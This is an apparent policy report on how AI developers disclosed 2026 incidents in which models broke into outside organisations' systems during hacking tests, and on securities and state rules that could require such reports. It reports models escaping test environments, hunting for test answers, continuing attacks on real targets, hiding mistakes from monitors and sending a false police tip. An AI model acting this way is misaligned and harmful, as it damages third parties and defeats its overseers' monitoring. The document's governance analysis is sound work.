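China had no single national law on AI in early November 2026 (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, had promised to speed up work on one (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). On 3 November it repeated the promise and said China would set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

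Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The article does not specify whether they should disclose these to the public or to a regulator. Wang also promised transition periods and supervised trials to make compliance easier for companies.

The officials' choice of examples fits the habit of publicising good news. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang told reporters that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international one. The incidents ifeng describes all involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese developers may have had none as serious, but foreign readers know about the American cases because the companies published them.

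China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ifeng reports. Either government could use it to warn the other about an escaped model within hours. State ownership might help, since the government would not have to get the details from a reluctant company. But the two governments could keep what they exchanged secret, so victims would still depend on one of them choosing to pass on the warning.

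## A comparison: models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents allow the fairest comparison available between types of owner, because they were similar and all four developers appear to have learned of them within about two weeks in July. OpenAI was privately held and controlled by a nonprofit, Anthropic was still private, and Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, were publicly listed. None of the four developers was state-owned.

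### What happened

Developers test how well a new model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs. They switch off the usual safeguards, give the model a task such as retrieving a secret from a fictional company, and try to keep it away from real networks.

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that the company had tried to seal. Some then searched for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

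The accidents at the other three developers had a common cause. All three used Irregular, an independent security-testing company whose test environments were unintentionally connected to the live internet. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The most serious result, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. One of Meta's models broke into another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information from them.

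The UK's AI Security Institute had a related accident in late July with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its testers had given the models internet access on purpose.

### Who knew what, and when

| Whose model | When it happened | When the developer learned | When victims heard | When the public knew | Who spoke first | How much came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to the victim on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose model it was | A post, two updates and a technical report of over 30 pages |
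| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one victim still out of reach on 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic | An account of each incident, with follow-ups in August and September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in the UK institute's tests | 25–28 July | Not stated | Not stated | 4 August | The institute | A government report that includes the number of test runs |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Late July, according to Irregular | Not disclosed | 5 August | The Information | A short statement |
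| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | By 18 September | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | A short statement |

The dates when Meta and Google learned of their cases are the least certain. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July and wrote that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known of the open connection before Anthropic's review. Irregular therefore probably told Meta and Google between 27 and 31 July. Meta or Google could have noticed something earlier, which would make its disclosure lag longer than the table below shows.

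| Developer | Ownership at the time | From learning to public disclosure | From the event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, nonprofit-controlled | 1 day (2 from the first alert) | 8–10 days |
| Anthropic | Private | 6 days | 91–120 days for the earliest incident |
| Meta | Listed | About 5–9 days | Unknown |
| Google | Listed | About 49–53 days | 110–140 days |

Meta's lag was about the same as Anthropic's, and Google's was about seven weeks. At both Anthropic and Google, more than half of the total delay passed before the developer knew anything had happened. The same was true of Claude's false police tip.

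OpenAI's one-day lag makes it look better than it should, because it had seen earlier trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to find agents misbehaving in a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face began the next day.

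OpenAI (2026) did not mention these episodes in its post of 21 July, though each was a safety incident in its own right. It described them in a technical report in late August, about three months after the first one. By that measure, OpenAI took longer than Google to tell the public. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the agents' behaviour was, so the delay looks more like a failure to pass news upward than a decision to hide it. OpenAI was also under pressure to publish. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in the industry wanted it to share more.

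### What Meta and Google said

Meta told reporters that its vendor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, that a Meta model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, and that it was still investigating, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta also pointed out that other developers had reported similar cases.

An unfinished investigation is a reasonable explanation for publishing nothing after five to nine days. But Meta issued its statement on the same day as The Information's article and, according to The News, after it. The investigation evidently did not prevent a short statement, so Meta could probably have made one earlier. Meta had a commercial reason to prefer a different day, because it launched its first coding agent that Wednesday (Osmonbekov, 2026, in Fortune). Whether the launch affected the timing of the statement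 is unknown.

The statement left a lot out. Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking for a time-stamped account of the incident. She asked when Meta first detected the activity, when it told the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done anything similar before (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Anthropic's post of 30 July contained the answers to most of these questions about Claude.

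Google's defence was that little harm had been done. Gemini treated the three websites as part of its test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google also said that the model stopped in all three cases once it identified its targets as real, that it caused no damage, and that the affected companies had been informed, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, added that her team had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. These points suggest a case for the seven weeks of silence, though they don't explain it. By Google's account, the victims, who most needed to know, had been told. Irregular had also told the other developers and fixed the fault.

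But Google was also withholding useful information, some of it to its credit, which weakens that case. One Claude model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas Gemini stopped. Researchers studying which kinds of training make models stop would have wanted to know that in July. Under the simplest theory of disclosure, a company with better news than its rivals publishes it quickly. Google's managers must have expected disclosure to hurt the company more than the favourable comparison would help it, or they may never have weighed the two.

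### How well the predictions did

Disclosures came in a cluster, as the theory predicted. Four were made between 21 July and 5 August, and each helped to bring about the next. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent. OpenAI then realised that its own models were responsible and disclosed this. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, found three incidents and alerted Irregular, which alerted the other developers. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept it quiet, the public might not have heard about any of these cases in 2026.

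Google did not disclose an incident when its rivals did. By 30 July, Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to search their own records, so outsiders had reason to think that Google had looked. In theory, this should have made its silence suspicious, but TechSpot joked in September that Google might have been "feeling a bit superior" while its rivals made headlines. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer with nothing to report from one that had chosen not to report an incident, so Google could appear to have nothing to report until the newspaper contacted it.

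These incidents count against the prediction that private developers would disclose more slowly than listed ones. The two unlisted developers took one day and six days to disclose them. Anthropic also disclosed accidents that probably no outsider would have traced to it. This fits the prediction about nonprofit control only loosely, since Anthropic was at most a borderline case. OpenAI, the clear example of a nonprofit-controlled developer, did not disclose its near misses from May and June until after the larger accident.

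Anthropic does fit the prediction that developers that visibly search their records will disclose more. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and published that number, along with the dates when it started the review, found the incidents and told the victims, so readers could judge how thoroughly it had searched. Meta's and Google's statements included nothing comparable.

Serious incidents became public faster than mild ones, the reverse of the general prediction. But the prediction included an exception for serious incidents that were likely to become public anyway, and OpenAI's case fits that exception well.

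### Explanations other than ownership

Hugging Face's investigation probably explains OpenAI's quick disclosure better than OpenAI's ownership does. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. It would very likely have identified OpenAI within days, so OpenAI had almost nothing to gain by waiting. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that defenders needed to understand what models could now do. It could have had both motives.

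The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had neither detected the activity nor contacted the company. Anthropic therefore faced little risk of being exposed by a victim, and something else must explain why it published.

Severity explains more of the pattern. OpenAI's agents did the most damage and OpenAI published first, while Gemini seems to have done the least and Google published last. Managers who thought their case was trivial might in good faith have seen no need to announce it. One of Anthropic's three incidents was much like Google's. It happened in tests run with the same vendor, and the model broke into a real company but stopped after working out that the company was real. Anthropic disclosed this incident within six days, but it had two worse ones to report at the same time and might not have written a post about this one alone.

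Each disclosure also made the next one easier. OpenAI had to announce something unprecedented. Anthropic could then list ways in which its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of which made Anthropic look better, and Meta could describe its case as similar to ones that readers already knew about. This helps to explain why Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents, but it makes Google's silence harder to understand, since Google could have spoken in August, after three rivals had already faced most of the public shock.

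Anthropic had money at stake as well. It sells itself to businesses as the careful developer, and its pending share sale gave it a reason to release bad news early and in its own words. Its first account, on 30 July, favoured the company by describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's decision to publish this less comfortable conclusion counts against the idea that it cared only about appearances.

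The share sale also complicates the comparison between private and listed companies. OpenAI was preparing to list too, so neither unlisted developer can show how a private company behaves when it has no plans to go public.

Anthropic, Meta and Google are unusually easy to compare because they shared a vendor, Irregular, had the same fault in their tests and learned of it within about a week. Sharing a vendor therefore does not explain why one published in six days and another in seven weeks. Meta and Anthropic also described Irregular's role differently. Meta's statement to CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*) began with Irregular's mistake. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular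 had never fully agreed on how the tests should run, which supports Anthropic's version.

Company culture is the hardest explanation to test. Anthropic attributed its approach to a "blameless postmortem culture", meaning a habit of examining failures without looking for someone to punish. Staff who don't expect punishment are more likely to report what they find. But the events of July can't show whether this habit would have lasted under any owner or depended on founders who controlled the company and cared about safety.

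### What four developers can show

If ownership had no effect and the four developers disclosed in random order, the two unlisted developers would come first and second one time in six, because there are six equally likely ways to choose which two come first. That is about 17%, too high to rule out chance. Even with three listed and three unlisted developers, the probability would fall to one in 20 only if all three unlisted developers came first. The evidence here is weaker than the one-in-six figure suggests, because the likely range for Meta's lag overlaps with Anthropic's.

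With so few developers, the comparison also cannot isolate the effect of ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlisted, unlike Meta and Google, but they were also preparing to list, made little besides AI, and had more serious incidents to report, though Meta's may have been as serious. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern in the table. Founders control both Meta and Alphabet, so neither is typical of listed companies.

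Ownership may affect disclosure, but this episode still rules out the claim that it overrides everything else. Anthropic volunteered these incidents even though it is privately owned, while the publicly listed Meta and Google did not. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, yet its early warnings did not reach the public or even the right people inside the company.

### Incidents missing from the comparison

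The incidents described above are those that came to light, and there were others. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the 2026 cases by two criminologists at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to think that the number of unrecorded AI incidents is large. It calls this number the "dark figure", a term from crime statistics for offences that never enter the record.

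Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which the company reported in September. Finding three incidents out of four is a good result, but a developer that reports three may well have had four. At OpenAI, automated monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two other reported cases. A monitor with that coverage would catch one instance in five if misbehaviour were spread evenly and each instance happened only once. In one of the two cases, models had been leaving themselves instructions to hide their mistakes, and the monitor took six weeks to catch it.

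The number of known victims has grown too. OpenAI's first post named only Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI added four accounts on four other services, and a few more from other tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that it has since been notifying dozens of outside organisations and expects the review of its agents' logs to take months. The one-day lag in the table therefore applies only to Hugging Face.

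Published rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's three original incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The institute deliberately connected its models to the internet and counted actions that fell short of a break-in, while Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. A developer that published only its own rate could look nearly 2,000 times safer than the institute's tests would suggest, even if that rate was accurate.

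*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 336 public reports of failures by AI agents, had the same problem on a larger scale. Much of the apparent pattern in how autonomous the agents were and what harm they did was due to the kind of disclosure each report came from. Its compilers warn against using the reports to measure how often agents fail. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to stress danger, but this warning does not help sell those products.

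The best evidence of undisclosed incidents comes from records that no developer controlled. Transluce, the nonprofit that called for independent checks after the police tip, studied the public logs of urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses for threats. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the logs showed AI agents trying to collect ordinary data from public websites. Three times between 25 May and 21 June, the agents began probing a site for weaknesses after the normal way of getting the data failed. The targets were a university's digital library, the American statistics website Data USA, and Australia's national health statistics agency.

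None of the attempts succeeded, so these were near misses. Transluce found the same pattern of behaviour as early as 6 March, before any of the dated break-ins in the table, and possible traces of the agents' activity from November 2025. The logs cover only agents that used that one website, and they record what an agent did but not who was running it. Transluce linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. The third remains unattributed.

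## Reporting rules that apply to listed companies

None of the four developers whose models broke into real systems in 2026 first announced it in a securities filing, although Meta and Google's parent company were both listed. Congress or the SEC could require listed developers to report such incidents in their public filings. Two existing American rules, one on mine safety and one on cyberattacks, give some idea of what such a requirement would achieve.

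### Mine safety records in financial reports

On 5 April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section requires companies that file with the SEC and own American mines to report each mine's serious violations, proposed penalties, deaths and legal actions in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, an American company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days.

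All of this was already public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator, had been posting its inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day. The rule also has no materiality test. Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate built by Warren Buffett, had to report that one of its coal mines received 47 serious citations and $219,000 in proposed penalties in 2014, a sum too small for any Berkshire investor to notice.

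*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines covered by the rule with 23,533 whose owners did not file with the SEC, to test whether repeating the information made any difference. The study followed each mine from 2002 to 2013.

After the rule took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a week fell by 13%, or roughly one fewer a year for every 500 full-time workers. At coal mines, where output is easy to measure, each hour of work produced 7.1% less coal. Christensen and colleagues estimate that wages were about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so the lower productivity cost owners about 0.9% of revenue. The journal version of the study,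 *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reports the same three changes.

Inspectors might have become more lenient with listed owners once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. But minor citations, which owners did not have to publish, also fell, and they would have risen if inspectors had been relabelling serious violations as minor ones. Public anger after Upper Big Branch might also have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues examined the response to a 2006 safety law, which followed a similar disaster but applied to every mine. Mines with listed owners responded to that law in much the same way as other mines.

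### Why repeating public information mattered

Share prices offer one explanation. Before the rule, investors barely reacted when the regulator posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, when companies also had to announce these orders on Form 8-K, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five days. A company's first filing had the largest effect, a fall of about 2% in two days, which suggests that some investors were only then learning about the problem. The evidence is fairly weak because three quarters of the companies never had to file one.

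The regulator's website was hard to use if you wanted to know about a company rather than a mine. It listed the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming under the Bridger Coal Company, which belonged mostly to PacifiCorp, which belonged to MidAmerican, which belonged to Berkshire Hathaway. Readers of the financial reports didn't have to trace this ownership themselves. Including the safety record in those reports also forced senior executives to look at it, since they have to certify each quarterly report.

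Public information about AI incidents is scattered across company blogs, government reports and news stories. Google's three break-ins matter to Alphabet's shareholders, but a shareholder who reads only Alphabet's filings might not learn of them. A table of incidents in each quarterly report would inform investors and require Alphabet's chief executive to sign off on the list.

Federal inspectors wrote the citations covered by the mining rule and visited every underground mine at least four times a year, so an owner could not reduce the number of citations by looking less carefully for problems. An AI rule would lack this advantage because developers mostly find their own incidents. The study is therefore good evidence that showing investors a safety record can change behaviour, provided that someone other than the company compiles the record.

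### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC's cybersecurity rule depends much more on the company's own judgement. Since December 2023, a listed company that suffers a cyberattack has had to decide whether the attack is material. If it is, the company must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Smaller companies had until June 2024 to comply, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on filings.

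Companies have four business days to report the attack, counted from when they decide it is material, not from when they discover it. They must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", a phrase that gives them some discretion over timing.

Only 36 companies had used the item by 12 November 2025, making 54 filings under it, according to Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) found that about two thirds of the cyber incidents companies reported after the rule took effect were filed under other headings on the form, mostly Item 8.01, a voluntary category for anything else investors might want to know.

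In May 2024, SEC staff asked companies to keep Item 1.05, the compulsory item, for material attacks and encouraged them to report other attacks under a voluntary item. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* counted 26 companies using the voluntary item from that April and 15 using the compulsory one. The voluntary reports are a benefit if the rule prompted them. They also show that a company can announce an attack without conceding that it was material.

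Early reports came quickly but contained little detail. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found that the first 11 companies to use the item generally filed before they had worked out what the attack would cost. Microsoft, one of the 11, reported in January 2024 that hackers linked to a foreign government had read some senior executives' emails, but said it had not yet determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to affect its finances. Greenberg Traurig found that later reports were more specific about which systems and data the attackers had reached, though companies can leave out technical details that would hamper their response.

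The SEC's staff also told companies to look beyond financial losses when judging whether an attack is material. According to Debevoise (2025), the staff advised companies to consider harm to their reputation and customer relationships, as well as the chance of an investigation, and to file before they know the full impact if the attack is clearly material. On that reading, a developer that sells itself on safety could find an AI incident material even if it cost relatively little.

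Whether investors would care is less certain. Block found that share prices fell by an average of 3.1% between the day before an Item 1.05 filing and five trading days after it. The average fall was 7.5% for companies worth less than $2 billion, while share prices of larger companies rose by an average of 0.4%. The sample is small and the figures are not adjusted for market movements, but they suggest that the shareholder pressure that seems to have worked on mine owners would be much weaker at a company the size of Alphabet.

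Item 1.05 of Form 8-K would not require AI developers to report most of the 2026 break-ins. It covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so the duty to report falls on the victim. If Gemini broke into a listed retailer, the retailer might have to file a report, but Alphabet might not.

Five banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to scrap its cyberattack disclosure rule, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). One of them, the Bank Policy Institute, has since argued that AI lets attackers turn a public report of a breach into a working attack at machine speed, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. This is a fair reason to withhold technical details for a time, but a weaker reason to hide that an attack happened, since the attackers already know.

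The rule was still in force in mid-2026, but the SEC was reviewing disclosure requirements generally. It had already withdrawn a proposal to make investment advisers and funds report cyberattacks, according to CyberScoop's *SEC withdrawals cyber rules for investment companies, advisers*.

### A proposed rule for AI incidents

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose an AI version of the cybersecurity rule. They collected 7,856 current reports on Form 8-K that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the 7,440 with readable text, an AI model rated 67% positive in tone, 18% negative and 15% neutral. Most of the reports covered deals, financial results and other business news, and safety rarely came up.

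This shows what companies use the form for, but not how many accidents they leave unreported. A report announcing a new contract ought to sound positive, so a positive tone isn't evidence that a company is hiding something. It is more telling that the largest companies filed so few AI-related reports. In almost three years, Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine.

The proposal has several parts:

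- *Guidance.* The SEC would explain which AI events are likely to be material, such as a major outage, a systematic failure or an important change to a model's safeguards.
- *A new item on Form 8-K.* Companies would report an AI incident when it had a meaningful effect on their operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. One example is a model that misprices loans.
- *A standing section in the annual report.* It would describe how the company uses and tests AI, who oversees it, and which suppliers it depends on. Strauss and colleagues think this would get more out of the largest companies than Form 8-K.
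- *Enforcement.* The SEC would continue to prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI.
- *Fewer ways to stay private.* The SEC would count the investors behind a pooled fund individually, and more employees would count as shareholders. A company that had raised, for example, $1 billion privately would have to start reporting.

The last part would have the widest effect. Anthropic raised $141 billion before it listed, so under that cap it would have had to file public reports before it had raised 1% of that. OpenAI would have to report now. So would many large start-ups outside AI, which is a reason to expect strong opposition.

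The new Form 8-K item would probably have done little to get the 2026 break-ins reported. Gemini's break-ins had no obvious effect on Alphabet's business, so Google could easily have decided that they were immaterial and filed nothing. If it had judged them material as soon as Irregular, the testing company, told it about them in late July, it would have had to report them by 6 August at the latest, six weeks before it spoke publicly about them.

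A rule closer to the mining one would list events that companies must report regardless of cost. For instance, it could cover every case where a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. The table applies both approaches to incidents like those of 2026, assuming they happened after Anthropic's listing.

| Incident | If companies report only material events | If they report every break-in |
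|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | Not covered, because OpenAI is private | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Claude enters three organisations | Doubtful, though Anthropic's reputation rests on safety | Reportable |
| A Meta model enters another company | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Gemini enters three companies | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Almost certainly not reportable | Not reportable, because Claude used a public form |

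The police tip shows the weakness of a fixed list. Whoever writes the list would have to foresee what AI models might do wrong, and models keep behaving in ways their developers didn't expect. A general clause covering serious unintended actions would help, but companies would then have to use their own judgement again about what to report.

### The SEC's case for materiality

The SEC has shown no interest in either approach. On 4 December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors, voted to recommend new guidance that would ask companies to define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report on important uses. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies now tell investors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The securities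 law blog Free Writings & Perspectives notes that some members dissented.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day, saying that companies already have to report anything material about AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). In a later speech he argued that "prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology". He warned that if every new technology led to new compulsory items, the volume of information would obscure more than it revealed, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

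Atkins is right about annual reports, where companies already have to discuss material risks from AI. His argument is weaker for sudden events, because a company must promptly report only the kinds of event listed in Form 8-K, and AI incidents are not among them. It can usually leave anything else until its next regular report. The wait would be longer if the SEC adopts its proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. That proposal was one of three from May 2026 that would lighten reporting, and none was final by 1 September, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports end, companies should have to disclose more about events as they happen.

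The worry about boilerplate is well founded, particularly for the standing annual section. Companies already fill their risk factors with broad warnings about AI that are rarely based on their own accidents. If they had to describe how they oversee AI, their lawyers would probably write several more pages of similar text. Incident counts are harder to pad. Most entries in Berkshire Hathaway's mine-safety table are blank, but a reader can easily see which mine had the 47 citations.

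Cost is the other objection. Atkins told Congress in February 2026 that disclosure rules divert $2.7 billion a year to lawyers, accountants and consultants, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Chairman Atkins Advocates for Streamlined Disclosure Requirements in Congressional Testimony* (2026). That figure covers the whole disclosure system and equals about 3% of Meta's 2025 operating income. One more item on Form 8-K would add very little to it. In mining, the paperwork was cheap because the regulator had already collected the data, and the larger cost was lost coal production as miners worked more carefully. A developer might similarly have to run slower tests or delay a model. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, a question Christensen and colleagues did not try to settle even for mines.

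The SEC may also lack the power to write a rule meant to protect people other than investors. In March 2024 it adopted rules that would have required companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks, which Strauss and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. But in May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind them, arguing that it had exceeded its legal authority, according to DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026). A future SEC could disagree, but it would face the same argument in court. Congress does not have this problem, and it wrote the mine-safety requirement into law itself, so that requirement is a sounder model for AI incidents than anything the SEC could do alone.

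### Europe's broader test

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses impact materiality alongside financial materiality. A company has to consider how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right and, if it has not happened yet, how likely it is. In the earlier example of a model that disabled a clinic's booking system, American investors would care mostly about the developer's $100,000 settlement. Under the European test, the developer would also have to consider the $5 million of harm to patients.

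The reporting standard on consumers comes closest to covering AI. It deals with privacy, personal safety, discrimination and access to good-quality information. That last item matters because American companies' filings almost never mention AI's effects on public information. The standards are a worse fit for people who don't use a developer's products. For example, patients at a hospital whose systems a model breaks into are neither the developer's customers nor its neighbours.

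The directive applies to large companies whether or not they are listed, so in this respect it reaches further than American securities law. The original version would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025 EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to exclude most of them by limiting the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. The body that drafts the standards also proposed cutting the number of compulsory data points by about 60%. Mistral would have to report once it passed both thresholds, even if it never sold shares to the public. Foreign groups with large sales in Europe, such as Alphabet, are due to publish their first reports in 2029, covering 2028.

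Even before the cuts, this was a poor way to learn about incidents. Companies report once a year and decide which harms are material, though an auditor gives the result a limited check. An incident in January 2028 might not appear in a report until the spring of 2029, perhaps as one sentence in a passage on consumer safety. Impact materiality solves the problem of whose losses count, but it does not make reporting faster or help a company notice incidents it has missed.

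### Whether more rules would discourage listing

If only listed developers have to report incidents, some may prefer to stay private. SEC chairman Atkins has told Congress that "regulatory creep" has made the path to a listing narrower and costlier, according to Mondaq's *SEC chairman Atkins testifies before congressional oversight committees*. That is plausible for a small company, for which lawyers' fees are a large expense. But SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $156 billion by listing in 2026, while the cybersecurity rule was in force. A developer that needs that much money is unlikely to stay private just to avoid an additional reporting requirement.

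Secrecy could matter more than fees in a company's decision to stay private. OpenAI already sees advantages in staying private for now, and a duty on listed companies to report every break-in would give it another reason to wait. Requiring large private companies to report as well would remove that reason, so Strauss and colleagues' proposals work better together than separately.

Companies can also move dangerous work elsewhere without delisting. Mine owners do not seem to have done this. Christensen and colleagues found that listed companies were no more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to private owners after the rule took effect, although they closed such mines slightly more often. AI developers would find it easier because their work, unlike a mine, can be moved. A developer could hire a private contractor to run its hacking tests and leave the records with the contractor. To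 prevent this, a rule would have to count a contractor's incidents as the developer's own.

### Who would remain outside

The SEC's reporting rules apply to companies with public shareholders, so they don't cover private developers such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, or the Gulf states' own developers. Anthropic has to file because it listed. Nonprofit control makes no difference, so OpenAI would also have to file if it listed under its foundation's control.

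Some listed companies fall outside US rules on prompt reporting. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong and follow its exchange's rules rather than the SEC's. Foreign companies listed in New York generally don't file Form 8-K, and they are exempt from the part of the mining rule that requires prompt reports of imminent danger. An AI rule based on Form 8-K would need a separate provision for them. Congress could also require reports from a developer with no shareholders, as it does with the state-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, but it has no such power over a developer owned by Abu Dhabi.

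Even at listed developers, a rule based on financial materiality would leave out most near misses and most harm to people who cannot sue. Congress could cover these by dropping the materiality test, as it did for mine safety disclosures. Such a rule would have little to do with protecting investors, so there would be no obvious reason to apply it to Meta and not to OpenAI.

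## Reporting rules that apply to what a developer builds

Lawmakers can treat Meta and OpenAI alike by writing an activity-based rule, which applies because of what a company builds or does, regardless of who owns it. California, New York and the European Union have all written such rules for AI developers. But California and New York define a reportable incident so narrowly that most of the 2026 break-ins would fall outside their rules, and the European definition is uncertain. American regulators have had more success with self-driving cars, where companies must report certain crashes whether or not they think the crashes matter.

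### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

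- Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

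A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the deadline runs from discovery, the act does not penalise slow detection. Even if the act had covered Claude's false police tip, the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip would not have counted towards the deadline.

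Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.00025% for one with revenue of $400 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it, so a small AI unit in a large group counts as a large developer. Under financial materiality rules, by contrast, a large parent company can more easily leave an AI incident out of its filings. The act doesn't exempt nonprofits or foreign state-owned developers, though California might struggle to collect a fine from the latter.

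The computing threshold may exclude more developers than the revenue threshold does. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at once and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

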